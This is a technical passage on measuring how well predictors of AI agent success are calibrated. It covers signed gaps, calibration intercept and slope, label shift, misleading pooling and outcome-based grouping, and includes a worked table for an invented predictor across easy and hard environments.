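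Average confidence minus the success rate doesn't have this bias, because chance errors are equally likely to raise or lower it. For the same predictor, the standard error of this difference is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 4.1 points with 100. The difference also shows whether the predictions are too high or too low.

Lin and colleagues simulated a predictor that was calibrated at every step, with the same number of runs at each step as in their HotpotQA experiment. The ECE at its worst step was typically 2.2 times its combined ECE, and sometimes as much as five times. The real agent's ratio was 2.3, so ECE alone gave no evidence that its calibration changed during the run. The signed gap did give evidence of a change, rising by 38 points between the early and late steps (95% interval 25 to 51 points).

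A signed gap can miss errors that cancel within an environment, such as predictions that are too high near 1 and too low near 0. It helps to also report two numbers from the recalibration methods described earlier. The calibration intercept, fitted on its own, should be 0, and the calibration slope from Platt scaling should be 1. Under label shift, a predictor that was calibrated in its source environment will have an intercept near ln r and a slope near 1. A slope far from 1 therefore suggests that the base-rate correction won't be enough.

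Evaluators can also choose groups that make the predictor look better calibrated than it is. They might combine an environment where its predictions are 20 points too high with one where they are 20 points too low, under the label "coding". Leaving out small groups can have the same effect. Lin and colleagues excluded steps with fewer than 30 predictions when looking for the worst ECE, which removed steps 5 and 6, where the signed gaps were largest. They recommend reporting the signed gap and the number of runs for such groups.

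The best protection is to fix the list of environments before looking at the results and to report every environment. With 20 environments, there is still a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero even if the predictor is calibrated in all of them. A single borderline result justifies labeling more runs in that environment but not changing the predictor.

Evaluators can still search for groups they didn't expect, as long as they test any they find on new data. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes a method that uses one part of a dataset to learn where a predictor's errors lie and another part to measure them. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, Qwen3-8B's combined results suggested only moderate miscalibration, but the method found large errors in opposite directions.

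Correct predictions can look miscalibrated if the evaluator groups runs by their outcomes. Among successful runs, for example, the success rate is 100%, so every prediction below 1 appears too low. The problem is harder to spot when the evaluator uses the outcomes to decide which tasks are hard. Suppose an agent attempts each task twice and always has a 50% chance of success. The evaluator calls a task hard if both attempts fail and easy otherwise. The success rate is then 0% on "hard" tasks and 67% on "easy" ones, so a correct prediction of 0.5 looks wrong for both groups, although all the tasks are equally difficult. Difficulty ratings need to come from other runs, other agents or the task descriptions.

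Grouping predictions by the final length of a run causes a similar problem. In the HotpotQA experiment, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Nobody knows at step 1 how long a run will be. A constant prediction of 0.657 is calibrated at that step, but it would look 11 points too low for the three-step runs and 52 points too high for the six-step ones. Lin and colleagues therefore group predictions by the number of steps so far, which is known when the prediction is made.

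### A minimal report for each environment

For each agent and environment, a useful report includes at least the number of labelled runs, the base rate, the average confidence, the AUROC, and the Brier score, along with the Brier score from always predicting the base rate. Readers can calculate the signed gap from the base rate and average confidence, but the report should give an interval for it. If there are enough runs, the evaluator should also report the intercept and slope.

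The constant is necessary because its own score, t(1 − t) at a base rate of t, drops from 0.25 when half the runs succeed to 0.05 when 95% do. Lin and colleagues cite a formula by Murphy (1973) that relates the predictor's score to the constant's:

Brier score = t(1 − t) + calibration error − resolution.

Calibration error is squared here, as in the earlier decomposition. Resolution is the average squared distance between the base rate and the success rate among runs with the same prediction. It measures how well the predictor separates runs with different chances of success. The predictor beats the constant only if its resolution is larger than its calibration error.

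The next table applies this to an invented predictor, trained on equal numbers of runs from an easy environment and a hard one and tested on 200 new runs from each. Its only input is the automatic check, so it predicts a success probability of 0.727 for every flagged run and 0.222 for every unflagged one. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Both together | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled runs | 400 | 200 | 200 |
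| Base rate | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Average confidence | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Average confidence minus base rate | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) | −0.22 (−0.27 to −0.17) | +0.22 (0.17 to 0.28) |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.187 | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| Brier score of a constant at the base rate | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| Calibration slope | 1.0 | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3) | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) |

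In each environment, the predictor's predictions are wrong by 22 points on average and its Brier score is worse than a constant's, although the combined column makes it look perfectly calibrated and clearly better than the constant. With the 0.7 threshold from earlier, the developer again accepts every flagged run in the hard environment and pays $42 per run instead of $30.

The separate columns also suggest that the base-rate correction suits both environments. The AUROC is well above 0.5 in both, so the check is informative. The slopes are close to 1 and the intercepts are ln 4 and −ln 4, as expected under label shift when the base rate moves from 50% to 80% or 20%. The correction lowers the Brier scores to 0.130 in the easy environment and 0.133 in the hard one, so the predictor now beats the constant in both.

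The intervals for the slope are wide even with 200 runs, so an evaluator with only 50 could leave the slope out. The precision of the AUROC estimate is limited by the number of runs with the rarer outcome. The easy environment has only 40 failures, which gives an AUROC interval of 0.67 to 0.83.

These intervals treat every run as independent. If the agent attempts each task several times, the evaluator should calculate the intervals by resampling whole tasks, as Hathidara does, and also report the within-task AUROC. If the predictor gives a new probability after every step, the report needs separate rows for early and late steps, and it must state whether the base rate counts runs or steps. On ALFWorld, that choice changes the base rate from 20% to 6%.
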